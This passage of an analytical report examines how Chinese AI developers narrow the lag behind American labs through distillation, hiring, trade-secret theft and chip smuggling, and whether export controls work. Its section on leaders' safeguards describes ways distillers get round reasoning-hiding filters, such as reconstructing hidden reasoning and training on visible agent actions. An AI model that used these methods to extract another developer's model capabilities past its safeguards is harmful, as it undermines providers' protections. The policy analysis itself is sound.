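### The Institute for Progress estimate

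The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that distillation helps Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 months on the top American ones. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, the American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on past growth in capabilities with compute, IFP estimates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months before distillation.

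These figures imply a particular gain in compute. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, then

lead in months = 13 × log₂(compute ratio) / log₂(16) = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

A 16-fold compute gap is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months takes two doublings, or a fourfold gain. Distillation therefore lets a Chinese laboratory perform as if it had a quarter of the Americans' compute instead of a sixteenth. This fits Epoch AI's "several-fold" estimate, but the two estimates are not independent because both rely on the R1 experiments.

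The estimate also suggests why people disagree so much about distillation's importance. If 16 times the compute corresponds to 13 months of progress, the leaders' effective compute must be growing about 13-fold a year. A follower that keeps pace for two years multiplies its own effective compute by more than 160, which is far more than the fourfold gain from distillation. So the sceptics can be right that distillation isn't the main driver of Chinese progress, even if it halves the lag.

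The 6.5-month estimate is less certain than it looks. IFP's figures imply that Chinese models should now be 13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months behind, which is the lag 80,000 Hours reports. But this match, like Azhar and Petrovic's similar calculation, doesn't show how much of the difference comes from distillation and how much from Chinese inventions or other kinds of copying.

The result also depends on which lag is right. Epoch AI's average for China is seven months, within a range of four to 14, and ChinaTalk's author would add two months because American companies keep finished models to themselves for longer. With the formula above, the advantage that Chinese developers must be getting from everything other than the amount of compute would be:

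| Actual lag | Months won back | Equivalent gain in compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 9 | 6.8-fold |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 | 4-fold |
| 9 months | 4 | 2.3-fold |
| 13 months | 0 | None |

If the lag is nine months, which is also about the lag on private benchmarks, distillation could account for at most a 2.3-fold gain, unless something else was holding Chinese developers back. If methods such as MLA and GRPO helped Chinese developers more than American ones, distillation would account for even less.

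The predicted lag of 13 months could be wrong too. Azhar and Petrovic estimate a lag of more than two years from compute, which would leave far more to explain. If the compute gap was only tenfold, as Epoch AI's comparison of spending suggests, IFP's rate would predict a lag of 10.8 months.

The last weakness is that the R1 experiments used small student models, while Chinese companies are distilling Claude into some of the largest models in the world. A student that is already nearly as good as its teacher gains less from distillation, so the fourfold gain may be too high for the best Chinese developers. On the other hand, IFP counts only distillation, and ChinaTalk's author thinks all forms of copying together are worth slightly more than 6.5 months.

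The Hindustan Times reports a somewhat lower estimate from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft. He thinks the Chinese lag, which the newspaper puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. At 3.25 months per doubling, an extra three to six months equals a gain of about two- to fourfold. That range seems reasonable, with the lower half more likely for the strongest followers.

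### Whether leaders can stop it

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers and use automatic filters to catch attempts to extract it. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent (ChinaTalk). Anthropic said on 12 October that distillers were getting 90 to 99 percent less reasoning from Claude than before (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*).

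The 90 to 99 percent reduction is Anthropic's own measurement, and nobody has audited it. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* also notes that the figure covers only reasoning taken through Anthropic's own platform, so it doesn't show whether distillers have given up or moved to other providers. Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will work, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

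Cutting the data by 99 percent would probably reduce the benefit by less than 99 percent, because the first million good examples are likely worth much more than the hundredth million. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is still 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in the R1 experiments. Copying a frontier model's abilities takes far more data than that, so followers should still lose some of the benefit.

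Hiding the reasoning protects some skills better than others. It works well for mathematics problems whose answer is a single number, because a student model learns almost nothing from the number alone. It works less well for programming, because the customer has to see which files Claude edits and which tests it runs. ChinaTalk points out that a follower can train on those actions, check the resulting code automatically and then use its own reinforcement learning. It also mentions research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models improved dramatically when they trained on the reconstructions. Chinese developers seem to have copied programming more than any other skill. Programming is also the most useful skill for hacking and for automating AI research, so the new safeguards may be weakest for the skill that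 safety advocates most want to protect.

Withholding a model is the surest way to prevent its distillation. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 to the general public, and it has seen no attempts to distil either. Yet less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched it at building attacks. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling weaker Claude models while developing GLM-5.3. If that is right, the rest of GLM-5.3's capability probably came from Z.ai's own training.

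The safeguards also cost money. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, and since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its filters block. Anthropic says the filters wrongly flag fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000, but a customer who sends a million requests could lose hundreds.

Governments have done less so far. In the White House memorandum, Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that paid access to American models was an "unprotected pipeline" for American intellectual property (quoted in War on the Rocks). The warning evidently wasn't enough, because Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, ran from May to July, after the memorandum came out. In July, Uren (2026) was pessimistic about American countermeasures in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*,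 but that was before the October results.

Just Security argues that technical defences will keep failing while distillers risk almost nothing. It proposes putting the distilling companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them, and then imposing financial sanctions. Listing looks weak, because the American government listed Zhipu (Z.ai) in January 2025 and Anthropic still attributed millions of exchanges to the company in mid-2026. Sanctions might do more, but China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

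### What a cut-off would do to the ratchet

Heavy reliance on distillation makes the ratchet objection stronger, because every new model that a leader sells gives its followers better outputs to train on. It also makes the ratchet easier to weaken than if followers gained mainly from knowing which approaches worked, because a leader can restrict who uses its models but can't take back that knowledge.

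The earlier equation for open progress gives a rough estimate of the effect. With homegrown progress (*h*) of 5 points a year and a copying strength (*k*) of 1.25, the follower trails a leader that gains 15 points a year by 6.4 months. If distillation accounts for half of all copying and the leaders stop it completely, *k* falls to 0.625. The lag grows to about nine months after one year and eventually to almost 13 months, close to IFP's figure. The leaders would double their lead without advancing any faster, and defenders would have twice as long to prepare for each new capability.

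Ending distillation would also reduce how much racing raises the level of open models. In this example, a leader that speeds up from 15 to 20 points a year raises that level by about 4 points after two years, compared with 6 points if distillation continues. Some copying would remain, so followers would still eventually match the leader's higher speed, but they would be further behind.

Distillation is also unlikely to stop completely, since a follower needs only one strong model to distil. If Anthropic protects Claude well and another leader protects its models badly, distillers will use the other leader's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a way to coordinate against distillation, according to Fudan University, which should help. But followers can also distil each other's models. Once one Chinese company has distilled Claude and published the weights of the result, any other company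 can run that model on its own machines and distil it without needing an account that an American company could block.

Cutting followers off might also make them more independent. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese laboratories distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast". The Hindustan Times suggests American laboratories may come to regret closing off access. Chinese companies that could no longer distil would fall further behind at first, but they would have more reason to build the training environments and research tools they now lack. In the equation, *k* would fall immediately and *h* might rise over the following years. A higher *h* would make it riskier for the leaders to slow down later.

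## How techniques spread through researchers who move and talk

Researchers who change jobs, or talk to friends at rival companies, can pass on techniques that can't be learned from a model's outputs. An AI company can close a customer's account, but departing employees still remember what they learned. This probably helps followers, though less than distillation does, and many of the job changes are from one leading company to another or from a follower to a leader.

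### What researchers know that papers leave out

A paper usually describes a method that worked. Its authors also know what they tried first, which settings stopped working when the model got bigger, and how to tell early that a large training run is going wrong. Economists call this practical skill know-how, and they call the part that is hard to write down tacit knowledge.

Knowing which ideas failed can save a laboratory a lot of money. In the earlier example, a laboratory knows that one of its ten ideas works and spends $110 million on average to find it, at $20 million a test. If it hires someone who has watched seven of those ideas fail elsewhere, only three remain and the search costs $40 million on average, even if the recruit brings no documents and doesn't know which idea works.

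Engineers also share know-how without changing jobs. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) studied American steel minimills, which melt scrap instead of making steel from ore. Managers at all ten firms in his main sample said their engineers traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer would help if the information was useful but not vital to his own firm, and would expect help in return. Some firms trained competitors' workers for free.

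The trading had to be reciprocal. As someone at one firm said, "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows". If AI researchers behave similarly, know-how should spread fastest among the leaders, because a follower that is months behind has less to offer. DeepSeek's efficiency methods would be worth trading for, but DeepSeek publishes them, so others can learn them without trading.

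Firms could keep their techniques secret if they wanted to. One minimill kept a rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at an industry meeting. An eleventh firm, Quanex, allowed no visits and traded no know-how. Von Hippel also heard that trading was common among aerospace firms but rare among makers of powdered metals, so the steel findings may not apply to AI. AI researchers do gossip, which is how Anson Ho heard about Anthropic's early work on reasoning models.

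### California's rule on non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has refused to enforce most of these clauses since 1872. In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston, where courts did enforce them. Each Californian company lost some secrets when employees left but gained others when it hired.

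In 2006 the economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Men in California's other computer clusters moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that state law matters. But in other industries, Californians changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

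### Moves between American laboratories

Anthropic is the best example of people carrying capability with them. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it had the top public model in late November 2026. By contrast, Thinking Machines Lab had frontier experience and a lot of money, but its first model, Inkling, was not at the frontier. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024, founded the company the following February and raised $2 billion within five months, according to OhmyNews.

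In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from other leading labs for its new Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought it was still too early to judge the result. By late November, Tom's Hardware ranked a Meta model between Anthropic's best and the best Chinese one. The hiring may well have helped, but Meta also has enormous computing resources, so this ranking doesn't show how much the recruits contributed.

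These moves bring the leading laboratories closer together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first team is less careful when its lead over the second is smaller. Moves between leading laboratories probably also speed up progress at the frontier, because each laboratory repeats fewer of the others' failures. Followers can then copy the results.

### Returns to China

Chinese companies have hired some senior people from the leading laboratories. The Korean journalist 이, in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*, lists several:

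| Researcher | Earlier employer | New employer | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu Yonghui | Google, for 17 years | ByteDance, head of basic research in its Seed team | February 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI | Tencent, chief AI scientist | December 2025 |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind | Alibaba | Early 2026 |
| Tian Yonglong | Google and OpenAI | Tencent | July 2026 |

In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that three headhunters said they had helped about 30 researchers move from the United States to China in the previous 12 months, up from a single-digit number the year before. These figures cover only three recruiters, but the increase is large.

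Chinese companies attract these researchers partly by giving them authority. In July 2026 Tencent merged its language and multimodal teams under Yao, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI*. Junior researchers still earn more in America, as Epoch AI's comparison of salaries showed.

The companies that made the best-known hires have not produced the best Chinese models. ByteDance was still behind OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, almost two years after Wu arrived. It might have been further behind without him, and companies that are behind have more reason to recruit. Still, if a few senior recruits were enough to close the gap, ByteDance should have closed more of it by now.

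Know-how can also keep spreading once it reaches China. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team within a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). A technique that Wu brought from Google could therefore reach Tencent without further contact with an American company. The departures also make ByteDance a weaker test of how a company fares without distillation, because they may be another reason it fell behind.

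### Researchers who never left

Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in America stayed there. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at that year's NeurIPS conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. But the ten were unusually influential. One was Yang Zhilin, who did his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023.

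More researchers now start their careers in China and stay. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, while the share in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent. The study counted authors at NeurIPS, and their two biggest employers were Peking University and Tsinghua University. Leading companies publish little about their best methods, so these figures are a better measure of China's research strength than of how many people there know those methods.

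DeepSeek's staff show the same pattern. By June 2026 its seven main papers had 356 authors. The Hoover Institution found career records for 271 of them. Of those, 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 80 had some American affiliation. Johnston and Zegart's earlier study of the first five papers, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63 percent of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States. An affiliation can also be with a university, where a visitor learns how to do research but not which experiments failed at OpenAI.

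People who have never worked for a leader can't bring its secrets with them, although they can hear some from friends. The growth of China's research workforce therefore adds mainly to homegrown progress (*h* in the earlier equation).

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Researchers can legally change jobs and use their general skill and experience in the new one, but they can't take confidential files. What they remember falls between these cases. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American states' laws, even research showing that a process doesn't work can be a trade secret. A recruit who tells a new employer which seven ideas failed may therefore be breaking the law, but the old employer would struggle to prove it.

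Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described the chips, networks and software of Google's data centres for training AI models. In 2023 he founded a company in China, and one of its documents said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

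In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year minus one day in prison. He must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

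The theft seems to have achieved very little. In the August ruling, the judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyers cited the judge's finding that he never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company started (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). Blueprints for a supercomputer are of little use without the money, chips and engineers to build one. A large Chinese company could have made much better use of the same files, and successful thieves are less likely to appear in court.

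### How much this helps followers

Almost all of this evidence counts people rather than measuring the capability they brought, but the earlier estimates put a rough upper limit on that capability. ChinaTalk's figures imply that all forms of copying together save Chinese developers about seven months, and Saif Khan's imply that distillation alone saves roughly three to six. That leaves one to four months for everything else, including published papers, cheaper data, proof that an approach works, hiring, gossip and theft. People who move or talk probably save developers a month or two at most. But subtracting one person's estimate from another's is crude, and a single recruit could occasionally save much more.

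Know-how also flows towards the leaders. In 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Epoch AI says researchers move in both directions between laboratories with little computing power and those with more. The ratchet still works when know-how flows both ways, because shared techniques also raise the level of open models.

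Part of what a returning researcher brings would stay useful even if the leaders slowed down, as a smuggled chip would. Yao's experience building AI agents would still help Tencent if OpenAI stopped tomorrow, but his knowledge of OpenAI's current experiments is already out of date unless former colleagues keep him informed. So hiring adds lasting skill to *h*, while continuing gossip and new hires add to *k*, the strength of copying. Slowing the leaders would reduce only the contribution to *k*.

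### What secrecy would cost

A long waiting period between jobs would make some secrets less valuable. Suppose a leader adopts a new method in January and releases a model built with it in June. A researcher who joins a follower in January gives it a five-month start over rivals that wait for the release to learn that the method works. If the researcher has to wait six months, that advantage is gone, although details the leader never published may still be useful.

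California's law makes such a wait hard to impose. Companies can instead make staying more attractive. Chinese AI and chip firms are doing this by giving engineers shares, according to Stan. Compulsory waits would also affect people who want to leave because they think their employer is careless. Resigning to work somewhere safer is one of the few ways they can put pressure on that employer.

A company could also divide its research into compartments, so that each person knows only part of it. With five equal groups that never talk, someone who leaves can take at most about a fifth of the results. But if all five groups try the same $20 million dead end, the company spends $100 million to learn what it could have learned for $20 million if the groups had talked. Dividing research this way would slow the leader as well as its followers, though someone who favours pacing might accept that.

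The harm secrecy does to safety work is harder to accept. For example, experiments on removing dangerous material from training data have had mixed results, and finding out why requires comparing what went into each model and how the developers trained it. Leading developers treat much of this as secret. The minimill engineers traded useful know-how while holding back whatever was vital to their own firms, and AI companies could similarly share a test for dangerous behaviour without revealing how they train their models. They would find it much harder to share what they have learned about filtering, because that involves the training data they want to keep secret.

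## Whether chip export controls break the chain

Chip export controls could hold followers back even if every secret leaked, because a company that knows exactly how a leader built its model still can't reproduce it without enough computing power. In principle, then, a leader could keep advancing without raising the level of what its followers can build.

### Methods that need chips and methods that save them

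How well export controls work depends on what the leader discovers. If it finds a method that helps only in training runs on 100,000 advanced chips, a follower with 10,000 gains nothing from learning about it, at least for now. But if the leader finds a way to train any model with half the computing power, the follower can do with 10,000 chips what used to take 20,000, and export controls don't prevent that. Large-scale reinforcement learning is probably hard to copy without many chips, while DeepSeek's compressed cache is most useful to companies that are short of them.

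In the earlier equation, a chip shortage mainly lowers homegrown progress (*h*). If *h* falls from 10 points a year to 7.5 and the strength of copying (*k*) stays at 0.625, the lag eventually grows from 6.4 months to 9.6. But if the leader speeds up from 15 to 20 points a year, the open level after two years is still about 4 points higher than it would otherwise be, because that increase depends on *k* and not on *h*. Controls can therefore lengthen the lead without changing how much a faster leader raises the open level. To reduce that effect, they must leave followers with too few chips to use what they copy.

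### The rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It still bans sales of Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, but since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell the older H200 case by case. The conditions include testing in America, a 25 percent tariff, and a cap on exports at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). From December 2025 to May 2026 the government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

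Few of the H200s reached mainland China, partly because China's government wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. An American official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*).

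Under the rules as American officials enforced them, Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but could rent time on them in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts this limit at the equivalent of 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, or 223 of its newer B300s. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Most buyers of advanced chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, though qualifying American companies are exempt.

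The limit is low for a frontier company but not for a small one. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 758 H100s would need about five months to do the 4 × 10²⁴ calculations that Epoch AI estimates it took to train DeepSeek's R1. A model that required ten times as many would take more than four years.

The rule also has gaps. As written, it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. It also exempts chips for commercial uses such as social media, but Alibaba and ByteDance develop advanced models alongside such businesses (Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*). The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS now claims that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but it used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, and it had asked Congress for a law that would (WilmerHale's *US Government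 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

### Evidence that controls bind

The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. It produces about 50 times as much, so China's access to American chips narrows the gap considerably. The gap may be growing, since the AI Futures Project put it at five to one in 2024, but these estimates don't all count the same things.

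Export controls cause only part of this gap. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates, from data for 2024 and 2025, that the controls make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. But Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, so they would have had far fewer even at the same prices. They might have spent more if they had been free to buy the chips they wanted.

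Zhipu's experience suggests that a lack of money isn't always the obstacle. The company raised money on the stock market a month before it released GLM-5 in February 2026. Demand rose tenfold after the release. Zhipu ran out of computing power in about a week and stopped selling its main programming subscription, according to Huxiu's *智谱年内再融资50亿美元，算力短缺与商业化挑战并存* (2026). Chinese demand for AI computing power grew by 417 percent in the year to early 2026, while usable supply grew by 128 percent. However, Amazon also says it can't meet its customers' demand this year or next, so a shortage doesn't by itself show that controls are working.

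The loss of rented chips doesn't fit the timing of Zhipu's later delays well, although Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* links the two. Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. An anonymous source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The chip rental rule took effect only on 19 November and gave existing services 90 days, so it can hardly have caused Zhipu to miss a November date, but the source said it could push the release into early 2027 or later.

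Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent its chips abroad. If it loses all of that capacity, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which might delay Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027. This forecast also comes from an anonymous account. But Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for chips in Europe.

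### How chips still reach Chinese developers

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that Chinese companies get 24 percent of their AI computing power by renting abroad and 22 percent from smuggled chips, according to Mint. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

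The most important example comes from Froman's interview with Chris McGuire, who says the White House has stated that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. This is one government's claim about a foreign company, but it fits with Moonshot's preference for renting abroad. "Banned" is slightly misleading, because until November companies in Thailand could buy such chips without a licence, and it was legally unsettled whether they could rent them to Moonshot. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* also describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models. These patterns suggest that the models were trained on Blackwell chips, but can't show whether the developers rented the chips or smuggled them.

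Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. At the upper end of its range, smuggled chips provided most of the country's AI computing power. American prosecutors have charged three people over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, including servers from the manufacturer Super Micro. In another case, a company showed an inspector dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones.

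Better enforcement seems to help. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. In 2025 the United States had only eight export-control officers abroad, and it plans to have 20 by the end of 2026. But people in the industry told Mint that some small data-centre companies with only Chinese customers may now find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

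Even perfect enforcement might add only a few months to the average lag. The following table combines IFP's shares with the 16-fold gap and the earlier rate of 3.25 months per doubling:

| What China loses | Compute gap | Added lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16-fold | None |
| Rented chips | 21-fold | 1.3 months |
| Smuggled chips | 21-fold | 1.2 months |
| Both | 30-fold | 2.9 months |

These figures apply if every Chinese developer loses the same share of its computing power. A company that lost three quarters of its would fall back by six and a half months, roughly what Moonshot expects. The best open model often comes from one or two companies, so their losses matter more than the average loss. The figures also describe a one-time loss. The gap would keep growing if American companies went on adding chips faster than Chinese companies did.

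### What Huawei can supply

Whether chip export controls break the chain depends largely on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. IFP, cited by Feith, similarly estimates that Huawei will produce about 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States in 2026.

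Huawei's AI chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do at least 35 quadrillion. China also can't make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need, and only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

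Huawei has also depended on foreign factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip dies for it through a Chinese intermediary, in breach of the controls. Those dies gave China about as much computing power as a million H100s, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled in by the end of 2025.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that developers also complained about Huawei's software, which crashed often and was poorly documented. Many Chinese teams therefore ran finished models on Huawei chips and kept their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek is now trying to move its software to Huawei chips, and other companies may follow if they lose access to the chips they rent.

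### Heim's argument about flagship models

In his 2025 essay *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim argued that Chinese models could match American ones even though China had about a tenth of the computing power. A country with less computing power can still train one excellent model, but it can't train as many or experiment as freely.

For example, suppose America has 100 units of computing power, China has 10, and training one leading model takes 5. Both can train the model, but America then has 95 units left for experiments and serving customers, while China has 5, so China's 10-fold disadvantage becomes 19-fold. Heim thinks such a disadvantage would limit how many AI workers a country could run, how many research ideas it could test, and how many foreign customers it could supply.

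In practice, countries divide their chips among many companies, so how concentrated those chips are matters as well as how many there are. The AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China put 10 percent of that total into a single project, the project could compete with the best American company.

Heim expected Chinese models to catch up in 2025, and on most measures they didn't. The rest of his argument has held up better. Zhipu and Moonshot both had to turn away subscribers after releasing successful models.

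If he is right, export controls are least effective at what critics of racing most want from them, which is limiting how capable open models become. A shortage of chips to serve customers limits Moonshot's business, but once Moonshot publishes the weights, other people run the model on their own chips. One successful training run is therefore enough to raise the level available to everyone. Controls still help indirectly, because a company that can run fewer experiments will probably take longer to produce its next leading model.

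### Delay and denial

Export controls delay when companies reach a given level of capability but can't prevent it for long, because efficiency gains keep reducing the number of chips needed (the access effect). If that number falls tenfold every two years, the rate given earlier, a company with a tenth of the chips it needs would reach the level in two years, even if it never got another chip. If it could double its stock of chips every year, it would take about 15 months.

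A shortage of chips may also lead followers to find some of these efficiency gains themselves, as it seems to have done with more efficient forms of attention. In November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If such claims are true and the developers publish their methods, the controls will have made open models cheaper to build for everyone.

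Anthropic and Epoch AI's Anson Ho both reply that finding better methods also takes computing power. But a follower can reach a fixed level of capability without overtaking anyone.

A delay may still be enough where a defence is possible. Because export controls create the delay by holding followers back, they postpone the day when a dangerous skill becomes freely available. The AI Futures Project expects 2027 and 2028 to be the most important period, and for people who agree, a two-year delay could be almost as good as denial.

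### Developers and users outside the controls

Chip export controls on China don't apply to Mistral, Amazon or any other open developer outside the restricted countries, which limits how far the controls can hold back open models. In December, Amazon's Ergo trailed the best Chinese open model by only about three months, so a halt to Chinese releases would have set open models back by roughly that much.

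The controls may even help those developers. Mint expects American companies to take over many of the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent in Southeast Asia, possibly at lower prices. They could use some of that capacity for open models and some to advance the frontier.

Controls also do little about models that people have already downloaded. A criminal group outside China could rent the ten or so Rubin chips that Kimi K3 needs without coming near the limits in the new rule. McGuire proposes barring American chips everywhere from running Chinese models, which would make this harder. But the ban would be hard to enforce against someone renting a few chips, and it wouldn't apply to American open models. The November rule removed an export classification for AI model weights, which dated from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had never enforced (Morrison Foerster's *BIS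 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Export controls could lower *h* now but raise it later by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, the effort to make Chinese chipmaking tools is now driven more by competition in AI and the eventual need to replace Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Anthropic doubts that controls make much difference to China's efforts, because the country's biggest chip programmes began years before the controls and still haven't produced competitive chips.

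Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it would pursue independence in chips even if it could buy more from abroad. It did not let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which had almost as much raw computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A government that wanted its developers to catch up as fast as possible would presumably have let them in. Selling China more chips might therefore not slow China's own chip industry much.

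The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls stays mediocre. It thinks strict enforcement, extended to chipmaking equipment and components, could delay this until the late 2030s. On that view, controls on equipment matter more in the long run than controls on chips.

### What a wider lag in 2027 would show

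The lag might well grow in 2027, but it would be hard to say why. Chinese developers lost much of their access to Claude's reasoning in October 2026 and began losing rented chips soon after. A jump by the leaders would also lengthen the lag, while Anthropic's pause on general releases would make it look shorter.

The effect of the chips alone could be too small to notice at first. In the earlier example, where *h* falls from 10 to 7.5, the lag grows from 6.4 months to only about 8 in the first year. Benchmarks usually disagree by more than that. A training run also takes months, so models released early in 2027 will mostly have been trained on chips that developers had before the rule.

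Comparing companies would be more informative. ByteDance doesn't distil other companies' models but rents many chips abroad, so if it falls further behind in 2027, losing access to chips is a more likely cause than safeguards against distillation. If DeepSeek keeps pace after moving to Huawei chips, export controls are probably less effective than their supporters hope. Open developers in Europe and America can still buy Nvidia's best chips, so if they fall behind as much as the Chinese companies, the leaders have probably sped up.

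It also matters whether open models slow down. They have been gaining about 14 ECI points a year. If they keep that pace while the lag grows, the leaders have moved further ahead, but open models are improving as fast as before. If open models gain only 10 points a year, something is holding them back.

Neither result would settle whether controls break the chain, because followers could fall further behind and still speed up whenever the leaders do. A better test would be another advance as big as reasoning models, which DeepSeek released within months of OpenAI. If the next such method needs a lot of computing power, and Chinese developers understand it but still can't use it a year later, the controls will have worked as their supporters claim.

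## What nuclear arms racing shows about action and reaction

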